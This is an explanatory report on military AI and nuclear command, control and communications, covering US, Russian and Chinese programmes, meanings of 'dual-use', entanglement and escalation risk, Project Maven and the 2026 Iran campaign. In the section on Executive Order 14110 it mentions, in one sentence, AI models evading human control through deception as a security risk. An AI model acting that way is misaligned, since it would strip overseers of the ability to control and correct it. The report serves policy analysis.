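# Military AI in the United States, Russia, China, Iran and North Korea, and the Dual-Use Problem for Nuclear Operations

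## Nuclear operations and military AI: the basics

Military artificial intelligence (military AI) is software that performs recognition, prediction, planning, language or control tasks for armed forces. It ranges from narrow programs that pick out vehicles in satellite images to the general-purpose models behind chatbots. The United States, Russia, China, Iran and North Korea are all building such software into their forces. They present most of this work as conventional (non-nuclear), but much of the software is dual-use, meaning it can be used for both conventional and nuclear operations.

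All of the five states except Iran have nuclear weapons. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, lists nine nuclear-armed states in its 2025 paper *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*: the United States, Russia, China, North Korea, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan and Israel. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior officers of the US armed forces, wrote in their 2020 nuclear doctrine that Iran's missile programme and regional conduct raised questions about its long-term commitment to forgoing nuclear weapons. Iran still has no nuclear forces in which AI could be used.

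Nuclear operations are everything a state does to maintain its nuclear weapons, plan for their use, warn of an attack, decide whether to use them and carry out that decision. Launch is a small part of this. The people, sensors, networks and procedures that link leaders to nuclear forces are called nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the US version has roughly 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) cites a finding by US government auditors that most of these systems also support conventional missions.

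### The five functions

The US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of its handbook on nuclear matters, divides NC3 into five functions. The labels are American, and other states organise the work differently, but any state with nuclear weapons has to perform all five functions.

Force management means assigning, training, deploying and maintaining nuclear forces so that they are ready when an order comes. Planning means writing and revising plans for using the weapons. Situation monitoring means collecting and assessing information on friendly and hostile forces and on events that might matter, and it includes warning of an attack. Decision-making covers assessment, review and consultation when leaders consider using or moving nuclear weapons. Force direction means carrying out their decisions, including an order to stop, and it also covers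 the locks and procedures that prevent unauthorised use.

Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, assigns the same five functions to nuclear command and control (NC2), which is the exercise of the president's authority. Shanahan treats NC3 as the equipment and people used to exercise that authority.

Nuclear operations must meet two conflicting demands. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) calls them the "always/never" requirement. Forces must always be able to carry out a launch order from the president, whatever the enemy has destroyed, but must never launch or detonate a weapon by accident or without a presidential order. Software that speeds up an order helps meet the first demand but may make the second harder to meet.

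### From a satellite to a launch crew

Infrared satellites would give the first warning of a missile attack on the United States. They watch the whole surface of the Earth and detect the hot exhaust plume of a large rocket engine almost at once. According to *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), ground stations then process the signal and send it to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado Springs; US Strategic Command in Omaha, which runs the nuclear forces; and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Warning teams at NORAD and Strategic Command then tell their commanders how confident they are that the attack is real.

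The Department of Defense wants two independent sources that work on different physical principles, typically infrared satellites and ground radars, because whatever fools one is unlikely to fool the other at the same time. The radars can spot an intercontinental missile in mid-flight about ten minutes after launch, according to Knight-Boyle. The Congressional Research Service's account of launch authority notes that a missile fired from Russian territory takes around 30 minutes to arrive, and one fired from a submarine close to the coast might take half that. A president who waits for the radars therefore loses at least a third of the available time.

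Meanwhile, officers convene an emergency conference. They first bring in advisers who can check the warning against other intelligence, then more senior people, and finally the president. If the attack looked massive and came without a preceding crisis, they would probably call the president immediately. The Congressional Research Service cites estimates that the president would then have less than ten minutes to take in the information, look at the options and decide. The president does not need anyone else's consent.

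The president can also wait to respond, since American submarines would probably survive a first attack. Dumbacher's *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* points out that current policy allows the country to absorb a strike and retaliate later. The option to wait matters because warnings can be wrong. The United States received several false warnings of nuclear attack during the Cold War, and Greg Weaver, a former Pentagon nuclear planner, told Knight-Boyle that even today "there is almost no such thing as absolute certainty".

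A military aide who is always near the US president carries a briefcase with a book of prepared strike options and secure communications equipment. To order a launch, the president picks an option and proves his or her identity with codes from a plastic card called the "biscuit". The command centre turns the order into an Emergency Action Message, reportedly only about 150 characters long, which contains the chosen plan, the launch time, authentication codes and the codes that unlock the weapons. The whole process can take a single minute.

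Launch crews receive the order within seconds and compare its codes with a sealed card from a safe. For land-based missiles, five two-officer crews jointly control each squadron of 50. Each crew enters the plan number and unlocks the missiles, and at the set time its two officers turn their keys together, which counts as one vote to launch. Two votes are enough, so the missiles would launch even if the other three crews refused. Land-based missiles can launch as little as two minutes after the order arrives, while submarines need about fifteen minutes. Nobody can recall or disarm a missile in flight.

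In this sequence, situation monitoring produced the alarm, decision-making took up the few minutes the president had, and force direction began with the order. The planning had been done earlier. Strategic Command revises the strike options continually. When Russia dismantles a missile silo, for instance, planners take it off the target list. They can also build a new option during a crisis, which they call adaptive planning, but only for a small number of weapons, because lawyers and staff at three offices still have to review the result.

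### The kinds of AI that matter

Computers already do much of this work, mostly through fixed-rule automation, in which programmers specify in advance what the machine does with each input. SIPRI (2024) calls this rule-based AI and dates its use in American and Soviet nuclear command systems to the Cold War. Early-warning systems use it to identify missile launches and calculate their trajectories, then pass the results to human operators for checking. It also helps to transmit launch orders and aim missiles quickly, so it serves situation monitoring, force direction and part of planning. It is fast and predictable, but someone has to rewrite the rules whenever circumstances change.

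Pattern recognition, by contrast, uses machine learning. A program goes through a large set of examples repeatedly and adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs match the expected ones. It then applies the same parameters to new data. Deep learning, the dominant form of machine learning for the past decade, does this with many-layered networks and is good at handling images, speech, and acoustic or electromagnetic signals. It is well suited to situation monitoring, such as finding a mobile launcher in a satellite photograph or a submarine in ocean noise. Planners can use what it finds in their target lists, and a model trained on maintenance records could help with force management.

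Early warning is harder for AI than recognizing launchers in photographs. Dumbacher names the shortage of high-quality training data as a notable obstacle. There are no recordings of a real intercontinental nuclear attack, so developers would have to use test launches and simulations, and hope that a real attack looked similar.

A decision-support system is software that gathers information, assesses it or recommends options to a human who decides. The term describes the software's function, and the software may use any of the types of AI. Saltini and colleagues describe systems that merge sensor readings, intelligence reports and live communications into a single picture, which commanders can use to compare courses of action. Such a system would most directly support decision-making. It could also support planning by re-ranking targets as new information comes in, which might shorten the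 lengthy process of adaptive planning. A familiar worry is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement or contrary evidence.

Autonomous vehicles are aircraft, vessels or ground vehicles that steer themselves and carry out at least part of a mission without an operator. Most would contribute to situation monitoring by carrying sensors. A vehicle with a nuclear warhead would belong to force direction, because it would be executing the order. SIPRI gives the example of Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that will reportedly operate autonomously once deployed.

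General-purpose language models are the newest of these technologies. They use the transformer, a network design that Google introduced in 2017. Developers train them on enormous amounts of text, then adapt them to particular jobs through fine-tuning, which takes far less data than the original training. As SIPRI observes, this allows a model's abilities to be changed at relatively low cost, so an outsider may learn little about a military model from knowing which commercial one it started as. A language model could summarise intelligence for situation monitoring, draft plans, set out options for decision-makers or handle the paperwork of force management. An agent is a system, usually built around such a model, that takes actions across computer networks with little or no supervision. In principle, an agent could perform any of the five functions, including force direction.

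Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, judged in September 2025 that language models were too brittle, skewed and opaque for intelligence analysis that bears on nuclear decisions. More capable models have appeared since, so their brittleness needs to be retested, but the concern about opacity is harder to dismiss. Shanahan's other concern, which applies however good the models are, is that an analyst may use one for a routine conventional task, the output may end up in a nuclear assessment, and senior leaders may never learn that a model contributed to it.

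In *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command*, the Federation of American Scientists expects AI to appear first in early-warning sensors and decision-support tools. Dumbacher gives much the same list and adds planning systems.

### Stability and escalation

Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first attack. Counterforce is attack on an opponent's nuclear weapons or the systems that direct them, and so it is the main threat to a second strike. (The Department of Defense uses the word more broadly, for attacks on an enemy's military capabilities in general, air defences included.)

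A formula that US planners use for their own weapons makes the connection plain. The probability that a weapon arrives and detonates in its target area is

PA = WSR × PLS × PTP

where WSR is the reliability of the weapon system, PLS is pre-launch survivability (the chance that the weapon survives an enemy strike) and PTP is the chance that it gets through enemy defences. Multiplying PA by the probability of damage on arrival, PD, gives the damage expectancy:

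DE = PA × PD

In a hypothetical case where all four factors are 0.9, damage expectancy is about 0.66. If an opponent learns to find and destroy most of the launchers, so that PLS drops to 0.3, damage expectancy falls to about 0.22, even though the missiles themselves have not changed. A state with a thousand warheads could still retaliate with devastating force, but a state with twenty might reasonably doubt that it still had a deterrent.

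SIPRI defines strategic stability as the situation in which nuclear-armed states have no incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons. Fear, as well as ambition, can create that incentive, because a government that believes it is about to lose its launchers has a reason to use them early, even if it never wanted a war.

A conflict escalates when it grows past a threshold that at least one side considers critical, and nuclear escalation ends in the use of nuclear weapons. Escalation can be deliberate, inadvertent or accidental. It is deliberate when a state intends it, for example by striking first because it expects an imminent nuclear attack. It is inadvertent when a state acts deliberately but does not expect the act to cross its opponent's threshold. A cyberattack on a satellite that carries both conventional and nuclear traffic could have this effect if the victim concluded that the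 attacker was targeting its nuclear forces. Accidental escalation results from mistaken or unauthorised actions. These categories can overlap. A leader who launches on a false alarm intends to launch, but "accidental" seems the better label because the decision rests on a mistake.

### Deployed, tested, announced, inferred

Evidence about AI in nuclear forces is poor, and it can understate or overstate what exists. Governments keep information secret, and SIPRI describes what is public about plans and practices as severely limited. But governments that want to deter enemies and companies that want to sell systems also gain from looking more advanced than they are. Claims that a military system contains AI therefore need to be graded by the evidence for them.

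*Deployed* means that armed forces have the system in service. Fixed-rule automation in missile early warning is an example, and an old one.

*Tested* means someone has tried the system out, but forces do not yet rely on it. Saltini and colleagues report that researchers with security clearances at three US nuclear weapons laboratories were to test OpenAI's reasoning models on advanced research tasks, and that Anthropic worked with the US nuclear security agency to evaluate its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These laboratories design and maintain warheads but do not transmit launch orders, so the tests are evidence about nuclear research and provide little evidence about NC3.

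*Announced* means an official or a company has stated a plan, or has claimed a capability without showing it. For example, the Congressional Research Service reports that General Anthony Cotton, a former head of Strategic Command, said the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making" while keeping a human in the loop.

*Inferred* means that outside analysts have drawn a conclusion from indirect evidence. Saltini and colleagues concluded in July 2025, based on Cotton's statements and the laboratory partnerships, that the United States was "highly likely" to be integrating cutting-edge AI into its NC3. Two months later, Shanahan wrote that there was no evidence that any nuclear-armed state even intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems.

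Shanahan's position is hard to reconcile with Cotton's testimony to Congress earlier that year, which described AI as central to modernising NC3. But Saltini and colleagues rely on thin evidence, a general's plans and some laboratory trials, to conclude that the software is in use in the command network. Modernisation by itself is also weak evidence, since Dumbacher reports that most current American nuclear upgrades replace analogue equipment with digital and do not necessarily add machine learning.

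## Four meanings of "dual-use"

Export officials, nuclear strategists and AI regulators mean different things by "dual-use". A system can be dual-use in one group's sense but not in another's, so readers can easily mistake a sound claim about an AI chip or a chatbot for evidence about nuclear forces.

### Civilian and military

The best-known meaning comes from export control. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR* defines a dual-use item as one with both civil uses and uses in war, terrorism or weapons of mass destruction. The European Union's *Dual-use Regulation 2021/821* (2021) has much the same definition. It covers software and technology as well as goods, and expressly includes items that could help someone design, make or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their means of delivery. In 2026 the European Union applied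 this definition to its renewed ban on supplying dual-use goods to Iran.

The civilian–military meaning therefore covers nuclear weapons, but it groups them with tanks and artillery as military. Calling an item dual-use in this sense does not show whether an army that bought it would use it in nuclear operations.

The label also excludes very few AI systems. Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, observed that the leading work came from civilian laboratories and went mainly to the consumer market. Nearly any capable model starts out as a civilian product that an army could use.

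### Conventional and nuclear

Nuclear strategists call a system dual-use if it serves both conventional and nuclear military operations. Unless qualified, "dual-use" has this meaning from here on.

James Acton, a nuclear policy scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, applies the term to systems that already serve both conventional and nuclear operations. Software needs a looser test that counts anything *usable* for both, because a model that has only searched photographs for tanks might need little retraining to search for missile launchers. Calling such a model dual-use means only that a nuclear force could use it, so showing that one does requires separate evidence.

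### Dual-capable weapons

SIPRI's 2026 yearbook defines dual-capable systems as those designed to deliver both conventional and nuclear warheads. The term applies only to missiles, aircraft and launchers. Every dual-capable weapon is dual-use, but a radar can be dual-use without being dual-capable. Specialists cause some of the confusion by calling dual-capable weapons "dual-use", as Acton, Li and Zhao (2018) do in *Reducing the Risks From Nuclear Entanglement*.

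The boundaries of this category are unclear. Some missiles, reportedly including China's DF-26, come in a single version that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. Others come in separate versions that look alike. *Russian Nuclear Weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) lists Russia's Kh-101 cruise missile as dual-capable, although the nuclear version has its own name, the Kh-102. It also cites British intelligence reports that Russia has fired "de-nuclearized" Kh-55 cruise missiles at Ukraine. The distinction between versions may not matter to an opponent who cannot tell them apart in flight.

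### The AI-policy meaning

The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) introduced the term "dual-use foundation model" for a model that had at least tens of billions of parameters, was trained on broad data and could be used in many contexts. Such a model would generally have learned by self-supervision, which uses unlabelled data. It also had to perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify to perform well at them.

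The order gave three examples of such tasks: making it substantially easier for non-experts to make or acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws; and evading human control through deception. The definition still covered models that had safeguards against these uses.

The first example concerns a novice using a chatbot, whereas a nuclear-armed state already knows how to build a warhead. A small program that finds mobile missile launchers in satellite images could threaten a country's deterrent but have far too few parameters to qualify. Conversely, a model could qualify because it can guide a novice through making a pathogen, though it might never be used by a nuclear force.

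President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that his own order of June 2026 uses a different category, the "covered frontier model", which depends on a model's ability in cyber operations. The paper still describes such models as potential dual-use tools and compares them to sensors, lasers and avionics, which returns the term to its export-control meaning.

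### Entanglement

All four meanings describe what a thing can do, whereas entanglement is a relation between forces. Conventional and nuclear forces are entangled when they share weapons, bases, sensors or networks, so that acts against one affect the other.

One can occur without the other. If an air force runs copies of the same image-recognition program on separate networks for conventional and nuclear targets, the program is dual-use, but a cyberattack on one copy would not affect the other. Conversely, Acton and colleagues note that some American and Russian ports host submarines both with and without nuclear weapons. A strike on such a port could hit both kinds, even if each submarine had only one role.

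Entanglement can also change while the technology stays the same. *For Better or for Worse* (Acton, 2019) points out that Russia's early-warning satellites may have had no part in conventional operations so far. If the United States deployed long-range conventional gliders, which ground radars would mostly miss, those satellites would become Russia's best means of detecting a conventional attack. American planners would then have a new reason to destroy them.

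*Escalation Through Entanglement* (Acton, 2018) argues that such cases could lead to nuclear war. It focuses on command, control, communication and intelligence (C3I) systems, which are roughly NC3 plus the intelligence that supports it. The danger begins with what Acton calls an incidental attack, in which one side in a conventional war attacks its opponent's dual-use C3I to weaken the opponent's conventional operations, but also weakens its nuclear operations.

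*Inadvertent Escalation and the Entanglement of Nuclear Command-and-Control Capabilities*, Acton's summary of the article for the Belfer Center, gives several reasons why such attacks are becoming more likely and more damaging. Cyberweapons, anti-satellite weapons and precise conventional missiles threaten more of these systems than before. Digital equipment has given hackers new ways in, and budget cuts have left the United States with fewer backups. More American systems now support both nuclear and conventional operations. The United States, Russia and China also all seem to be giving attacks on enemy C3I a larger place in their plans for conventional war.

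If the United States attacked Russian or Chinese systems, the most likely result would be crisis instability. The attacked country would fear that strikes on its nuclear forces were coming next. It might disperse its mobile missiles to protect them, and Washington might mistake this for an aggressive move.

American leaders have less reason to fear losing their whole arsenal, so Acton proposes two other mechanisms for attacks on US systems. In "misinterpreted warning", leaders mistake a conventional operation for preparation for a nuclear one. For example, Russia might attack the US early-warning system because it cues the American defences intercepting Russia's conventional missiles over Europe. Washington might conclude that Russia was instead clearing the way for limited nuclear strikes on American soil.

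The other mechanism is the "damage-limitation window". US strategy aims to limit the damage the country would suffer in a nuclear war, probably by attacking the enemy's nuclear forces and intercepting whatever survived. This requires excellent sensors, especially for finding mobile missiles. If those sensors began to fail during a conventional war, leaders might feel they had to act before they lost the ability to limit damage. Acton later added a preface explaining that the plan would almost certainly fail against Russia or China. The window is still dangerous because political leaders may not know how poorly the plan would work.

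According to Acton, any of this would at first be more likely to lead to nuclear threats, or to conventional strikes deeper inside the enemy's territory, than to nuclear use.

The argument is based on incentives and doctrine, and the evidence is much better for the American system than for the Russian and Chinese ones. The war in Ukraine is a partial test. SIPRI reports that Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones to strike Russian strategic bomber bases and early-warning radar, and Russia has not responded with nuclear weapons. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russian leaders had less reason to see the strikes as the start of a nuclear attack. Russia's revised 2024 doctrine also emphasizes attacks from the air, including by drones, more than before as possible grounds for nuclear use.

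Acton's definition of entanglement covers shared systems as well as purely nuclear systems that conventional weapons could destroy. The danger to purely nuclear systems is real, but "vulnerability" is a clearer name for it.

### Three routes to nuclear forces

SIPRI's 2025 paper identifies three places where military AI could raise the risk of nuclear escalation. The first is NC3, where AI might detect threats, select targets or inform a decision on nuclear use. The second is the vehicles that deliver nuclear weapons, where AI would mainly provide autonomy, as Russia reportedly plans for its Poseidon drone. The third is non-nuclear systems that affect nuclear forces, largely because the two are entangled. SIPRI considers the third especially risky if AI leads both the user and the opponent to believe that a conventional attack on shared systems would work better than before.

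*Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, uses a similar division, except that its middle category is the structure of the nuclear balance. SIPRI's version is easier to apply to a particular system because it is based on where the AI is.

The answer can differ for two programs that concern the same object. Software that processes a warning satellite's signals is part of NC3, whereas software that guides a weapon towards that satellite is part of a non-nuclear system. The non-nuclear route also has no obvious limit, since almost everything an army does affects its nuclear forces a little. Anyone who includes a conventional system under this route should be able to name the nuclear weapon, sensor or decision it would affect.

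### Five hard cases

The route in the last column is for AI placed inside the system itself.

| Case | Civilian–military | Conventional–nuclear | Dual-capable | AI-policy | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early-warning satellite | No | Yes | No | No | NC3 |
| Iskander launcher | No | Yes | Yes | No | Delivery vehicle |
| Bomber with two roles | No | Yes | Yes | No | Delivery vehicle |
| Spare-parts model | Usually | Yes | No | No | NC3, on a broad definition |
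| Commercial language model | Yes | Potentially | No | Depends on its abilities | Depends on its use |

American early-warning satellites served only a nuclear role until the mid-1980s, according to a passage from Acton in The National Interest's *How Russia, China or America Could Accidentally Start a Nuclear War*. They now also trigger defences against conventional ballistic missiles. An article in War on the Rocks argues that the only plausible purpose of attacking a purely nuclear warning system would be to prepare for nuclear use. An attack on a dual-use satellite might only be meant to help conventional missiles get past those defences. Because the same satellites serve both roles, an AI algorithm that engineers added to detect conventional missiles sooner could also alter the nuclear warning.

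Russia's Iskander launcher, which is in service, fires short-range ballistic and cruise missiles that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads. Kristensen and colleagues include Iskander missiles among the dual-capable weapons Russia has used in its strikes on Ukraine. SIPRI cites the launcher as an example of entanglement but does not say that it uses AI, so its route in the table is hypothetical. AI in the missile's guidance would be inside a nuclear delivery vehicle even when the warhead was conventional. An opponent's program for finding Iskander launchers would take the non-nuclear route. Its developers might only want to stop a conventional bombardment, but any launcher it found could be carrying nuclear warheads.

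The bomber is a similar case, but its crew may be optional. Boulanin and colleagues describe the American B-21 Raider as a dual-capable bomber that would reportedly be able to fly without a crew. They also quote a US Air Force document on uncrewed aircraft, which warned that nuclear strike might not be feasible without new safeguards and "even then may not be considered". Software for uncrewed conventional flights would still be installed on an aircraft that can deliver nuclear weapons, and policy would be the main barrier to using it on nuclear missions.

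A model that schedules spare parts for both conventional and nuclear forces is the hardest of the five to classify. SIPRI's examples of AI in NC3 cover warning, targeting and decisions, which would exclude maintenance. But the Pentagon counts force management, which includes maintenance, among its five NC3 functions. Boulanin and colleagues also discuss force management under command and control. Under that broader definition, the model is part of NC3 whenever it schedules work on nuclear forces. It would also entangle the two forces if they depended on a single copy, because one corrupted database could then ground both conventional and nuclear aircraft.

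Whether a commercial language model becomes part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) depends on how it is used. It would if an early-warning centre used it to summarise alerts, but not if a staff officer used it to think through a conventional military problem. Shanahan still includes this second kind of use among those that leaders of nuclear-armed states should examine for nuclear risk. An inspector would have trouble telling the two uses apart from the software alone.

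The number of possible users is growing. The Congressional Research Service reports that in June 2026 Trump directed US national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals". These professionals could include people who plan for nuclear forces, but the directive only concerns access and is not evidence that any of them use a language model for nuclear work.

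## United States programmes

The US armed forces use AI widely in conventional operations, but most public information about AI in their nuclear operations concerns plans. The two areas are connected because the Pentagon wants to link a joint command network to nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), and because the nuclear weapons laboratories have worked with some of the same commercial language models that officers use for conventional planning.

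### Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017, after drones over Iraq and Afghanistan recorded far more video than analysts could watch. Google helped at first but left in 2018 when its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took its place. The programme's main product is now the Maven Smart System. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, the Joint Staff, the combatant commands and some NATO allies use it, so it counts as deployed. It reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. CSIS's more recent estimate of roughly 80,000 is based on Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months.

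The software puts drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and other data on one map. In 2024 it drew on 179 sources at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East. Computer-vision models search the images and draw yellow boxes around possible targets, and analysts check the labels. When a user picks a target, the software ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it, taking account of time, distance and fuel. The user can then order the strike and watch the result on the same screen. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said this used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving information between them by hand.

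All of that is pattern recognition and data handling. The language model came later, after Palantir and the AI company Anthropic announced in November 2024 that they would bring Anthropic's model, Claude, to classified networks. The model lets analysts ask questions in ordinary English, look for patterns across thousands of detections and get suggested courses of action.

The best public measure of Maven's effect comes from exercises in 2023 and 2024. A targeting cell of about 20 people from the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. Comparing an exercise with a real war probably overstates the newer system's advantage. The exercises also took place before Claude was introduced, so language models did not contribute to the reduction in staff. An unnamed US intelligence official told the journalist Katrina Manson that language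 models make targeting a further five times faster, but CSIS cites no test to support this figure.

In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a "program of record", which gives it a formal, long-term place in the budget. The Pentagon's request for fiscal year 2027 includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a companion system called the Joint Fires Network.

### GenAI.mil and the January strategy

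On 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a six-page memorandum setting out the current AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) describes it as the third such strategy in four years. Hegseth wants an "AI-first" force and ordered seven "pace-setting projects", each with a single leader and a first demonstration due within six months.

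Several of them would put AI close to combat decisions. Agent Network is to develop AI agents for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Swarm Forge pairs elite units with technology companies to test new ways of fighting, and Ender's Foundry builds simulations. Open Arsenal is supposed to turn intelligence about enemy technology into weapons within hours. Project Grant concerns deterrence, but the memorandum describes it too vaguely to tell whether it includes nuclear deterrence. All of these projects count as announced.

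GenAI.mil would reach more people than the other projects. Hegseth's announced goal is for it to give leading commercial models to three million civilian and military personnel, at every level of classification. The platform is older than the memorandum; the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) mentions talks in autumn 2025 about putting Claude on it. The full rollout would presumably include people who work on nuclear forces, so Shanahan's worry about routine model outputs ending up in nuclear assessments would apply.

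Hegseth also wants the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time for testing. The memorandum states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement that is not in statute. Officials had 180 days to add "any lawful use" language to every contract for AI services, a clause that was soon central to a dispute with Anthropic.

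The strategy's six pages do not mention nuclear weapons. The strategy also has a classified annex, so this omission is only weak evidence that the Pentagon has no plans for nuclear AI.

### Aircraft and drones

AI has flown at least two American test aircraft, the uncrewed XQ-58A Valkyrie and the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, includes both in a survey of nuclear-related systems because uncrewed aircraft like these could accompany and support nuclear platforms, though this role is only inferred.

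Saalman also lists the B-52H bomber, where AI would help with maintenance, planning and sensors, and the F-35 fighter, where it would help with predictive analysis and testing. The B-52 is part of the nuclear force, and at least some F-35As can carry nuclear bombs, so maintenance software for either could affect how many aircraft are ready for a nuclear mission. The group as a whole is graded "inferred" because Saalman draws on a mixture of official and unofficial reports and says only that AI "may have been" or is being integrated in these areas.

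### The campaign against Iran

The United States and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 2,000 by 5 March, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). The White House put the total at more than 13,000 in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Stanley said the campaign, Operation Epic Fury, had used Maven for strike missions "across the entire battle space".

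Officials were fairly specific about what the AI did. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports Stanley as saying that Maven merged radar, imagery and communications into one picture, identified the unit best placed to strike each target, and generated courses of action, including the direction of attack and the munitions. With Claude added, commanders could also sort targets by type, rank them by importance and produce a new list after reading damage reports. A Central Command spokesman described a more modest role, in which AI first screened incoming data so that analysts could concentrate on checking it. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in remarks carried by DefenseScoop that humans would "always make final decisions on what to shoot". These accounts are compatible, but none includes how long a person spent on each target.

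Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* reports usage figures from a Pentagon spokesperson. Classified use of Maven rose by 89 percent from one month to the next, and unclassified use by 38 percent. Peak daily use of generative AI rose by 4,425 percent and at one point reached about 20 billion tokens, the fragments of text that language models process. Breaking Defense says a heavy user consumes up to 250,000 tokens a day, so about 20 billion tokens would match the daily use of at least 80,000 such people. The Pentagon declined to give examples of what the tokens were used for.

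AI's effect on the strikes is harder to determine. CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Yet Cooper described the opening of the campaign as nearly double the scale of the "shock and awe" assault on Iraq in 2003, before Maven existed. The two comparisons may measure different things, but the second suggests that aircraft, munitions and planning time explain much of the campaign's scale. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment to Al-Monitor (2026) on Maven's performance. No published figure shows how many of the 13,000 targets software found or proposed.

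AI's role in targeting errors is also disputed. On the first day, a missile hit a girls' primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. Klare reports a preliminary Central Command assessment that American maps had not recorded the building's conversion from military to civilian use, and that the building had gone onto an AI-generated target list without adequate supervision. However, US officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, and Klare considers AI's role unclear. Both accounts could be partly right, since software could have built the list from an outdated map and passed the map's error on to people who had less time to catch it.

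More than 2,000 of the targets were command-and-control sites, none of which could have served nuclear forces because Iran has none. In a war with Russia or China, a similar target list might well include sites that also serve nuclear forces, and hitting them could cause the inadvertent escalation that Acton describes.

### From Maven to nuclear command

Since 2019 the Pentagon has been trying to connect the sensors, commanders and weapons of all its services. It called the effort Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), and later added "Combined" to the name to reflect the role of allies (CJADC2). The Pentagon's 2022 JADC2 strategy summary has five lines of effort, one of which is to integrate nuclear command and control with JADC2.

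Maven is now a core part of CJADC2. In his March 2026 memorandum, Feinberg justified the long-term investment in Maven by the need to make AI-enabled decision-making the "cornerstone" of the network. There is thus a documented path from a conventional targeting system to NC3, but each step is still a plan. US government auditors found in April 2025 that the Pentagon still had no framework to guide CJADC2 and no concrete goals for tracking its progress. The integration of NC3 has been announced, but "integrate" might mean little more than compatible data formats, and it is an inference that Maven's AI will reach nuclear command this way.

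In *On the Precipice*, a Federation of American Scientists paper on NC3 modernisation, Hays (2026) accepts that the nuclear network has to fit in with CJADC2 but worries that nuclear safety and control could be "diluted or sidelined" as the Pentagon pursues its other modernisation goals. The concern is reasonable because a nuclear network, unlike a conventional one, can't tolerate even an occasional wrong or missing message.

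In his March 2025 statement to the Senate, General Anthony Cotton of Strategic Command promised to speed up human decisions and referred to opportunities to "bridge the gap" towards adopting AI in the nuclear systems architecture. His wording suggests that most of the adoption was still to come, which counts against Saltini and colleagues' conclusion four months later that integration was probably under way.

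Cotton had explained the purpose more concretely in November 2024. In remarks quoted in TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025), he imagined a president asking how to carry out an idea. He hoped to offer options within minutes rather than say the command needed a couple of hours. The command also wanted AI to process intelligence and track the status of its forces. Cotton was emphatic that the command did not have, and never would have, anything like the computer that nearly starts a nuclear war in the film *WarGames*.

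Speeding up adaptive planning in this way would give a president more options in a crisis, but it could also leave lawyers and planners fewer hours in which to object. Cotton did not explain which parts of the review would be shortened.

At an Air Force conference in 2025, Major General Ty Neuman of Global Strike Command, which runs the Air Force's bombers and land-based missiles, described a use closer to a launch. Neuman wanted AI to choose the fastest and most secure route for a message from the president to a "shooter", arguing that a human operator could not work out which of a hundred signal paths an enemy had compromised. Neuman also wanted a human in the loop, because AI is only as good as its data and nobody could tell from the output that the data were corrupt. The two arguments are hard to reconcile, since an operator who cannot judge the routes cannot check the software's choice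 between them, though a crew could still authenticate the order when it arrived. Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force described less sensitive uses, such as predicting when equipment would need maintenance and spotting trends in cyber threats.

All of these uses have been announced, but the systems now deployed are older and simpler. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes current early-warning systems as semi-automated and suggests that newer AI could improve how they process and verify information. Official policy throughout is to keep a human "in the loop" for decisions on nuclear use.

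### The weapons laboratories

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy, oversees the nuclear weapons laboratories. Saalman classes the laboratories' use of OpenAI models and the NNSA's part in the Genesis Mission as stockpile management and security. The Genesis Mission is the Trump administration's programme to build an AI platform for science. Hegseth's strategy calls for the Pentagon to use that platform too.

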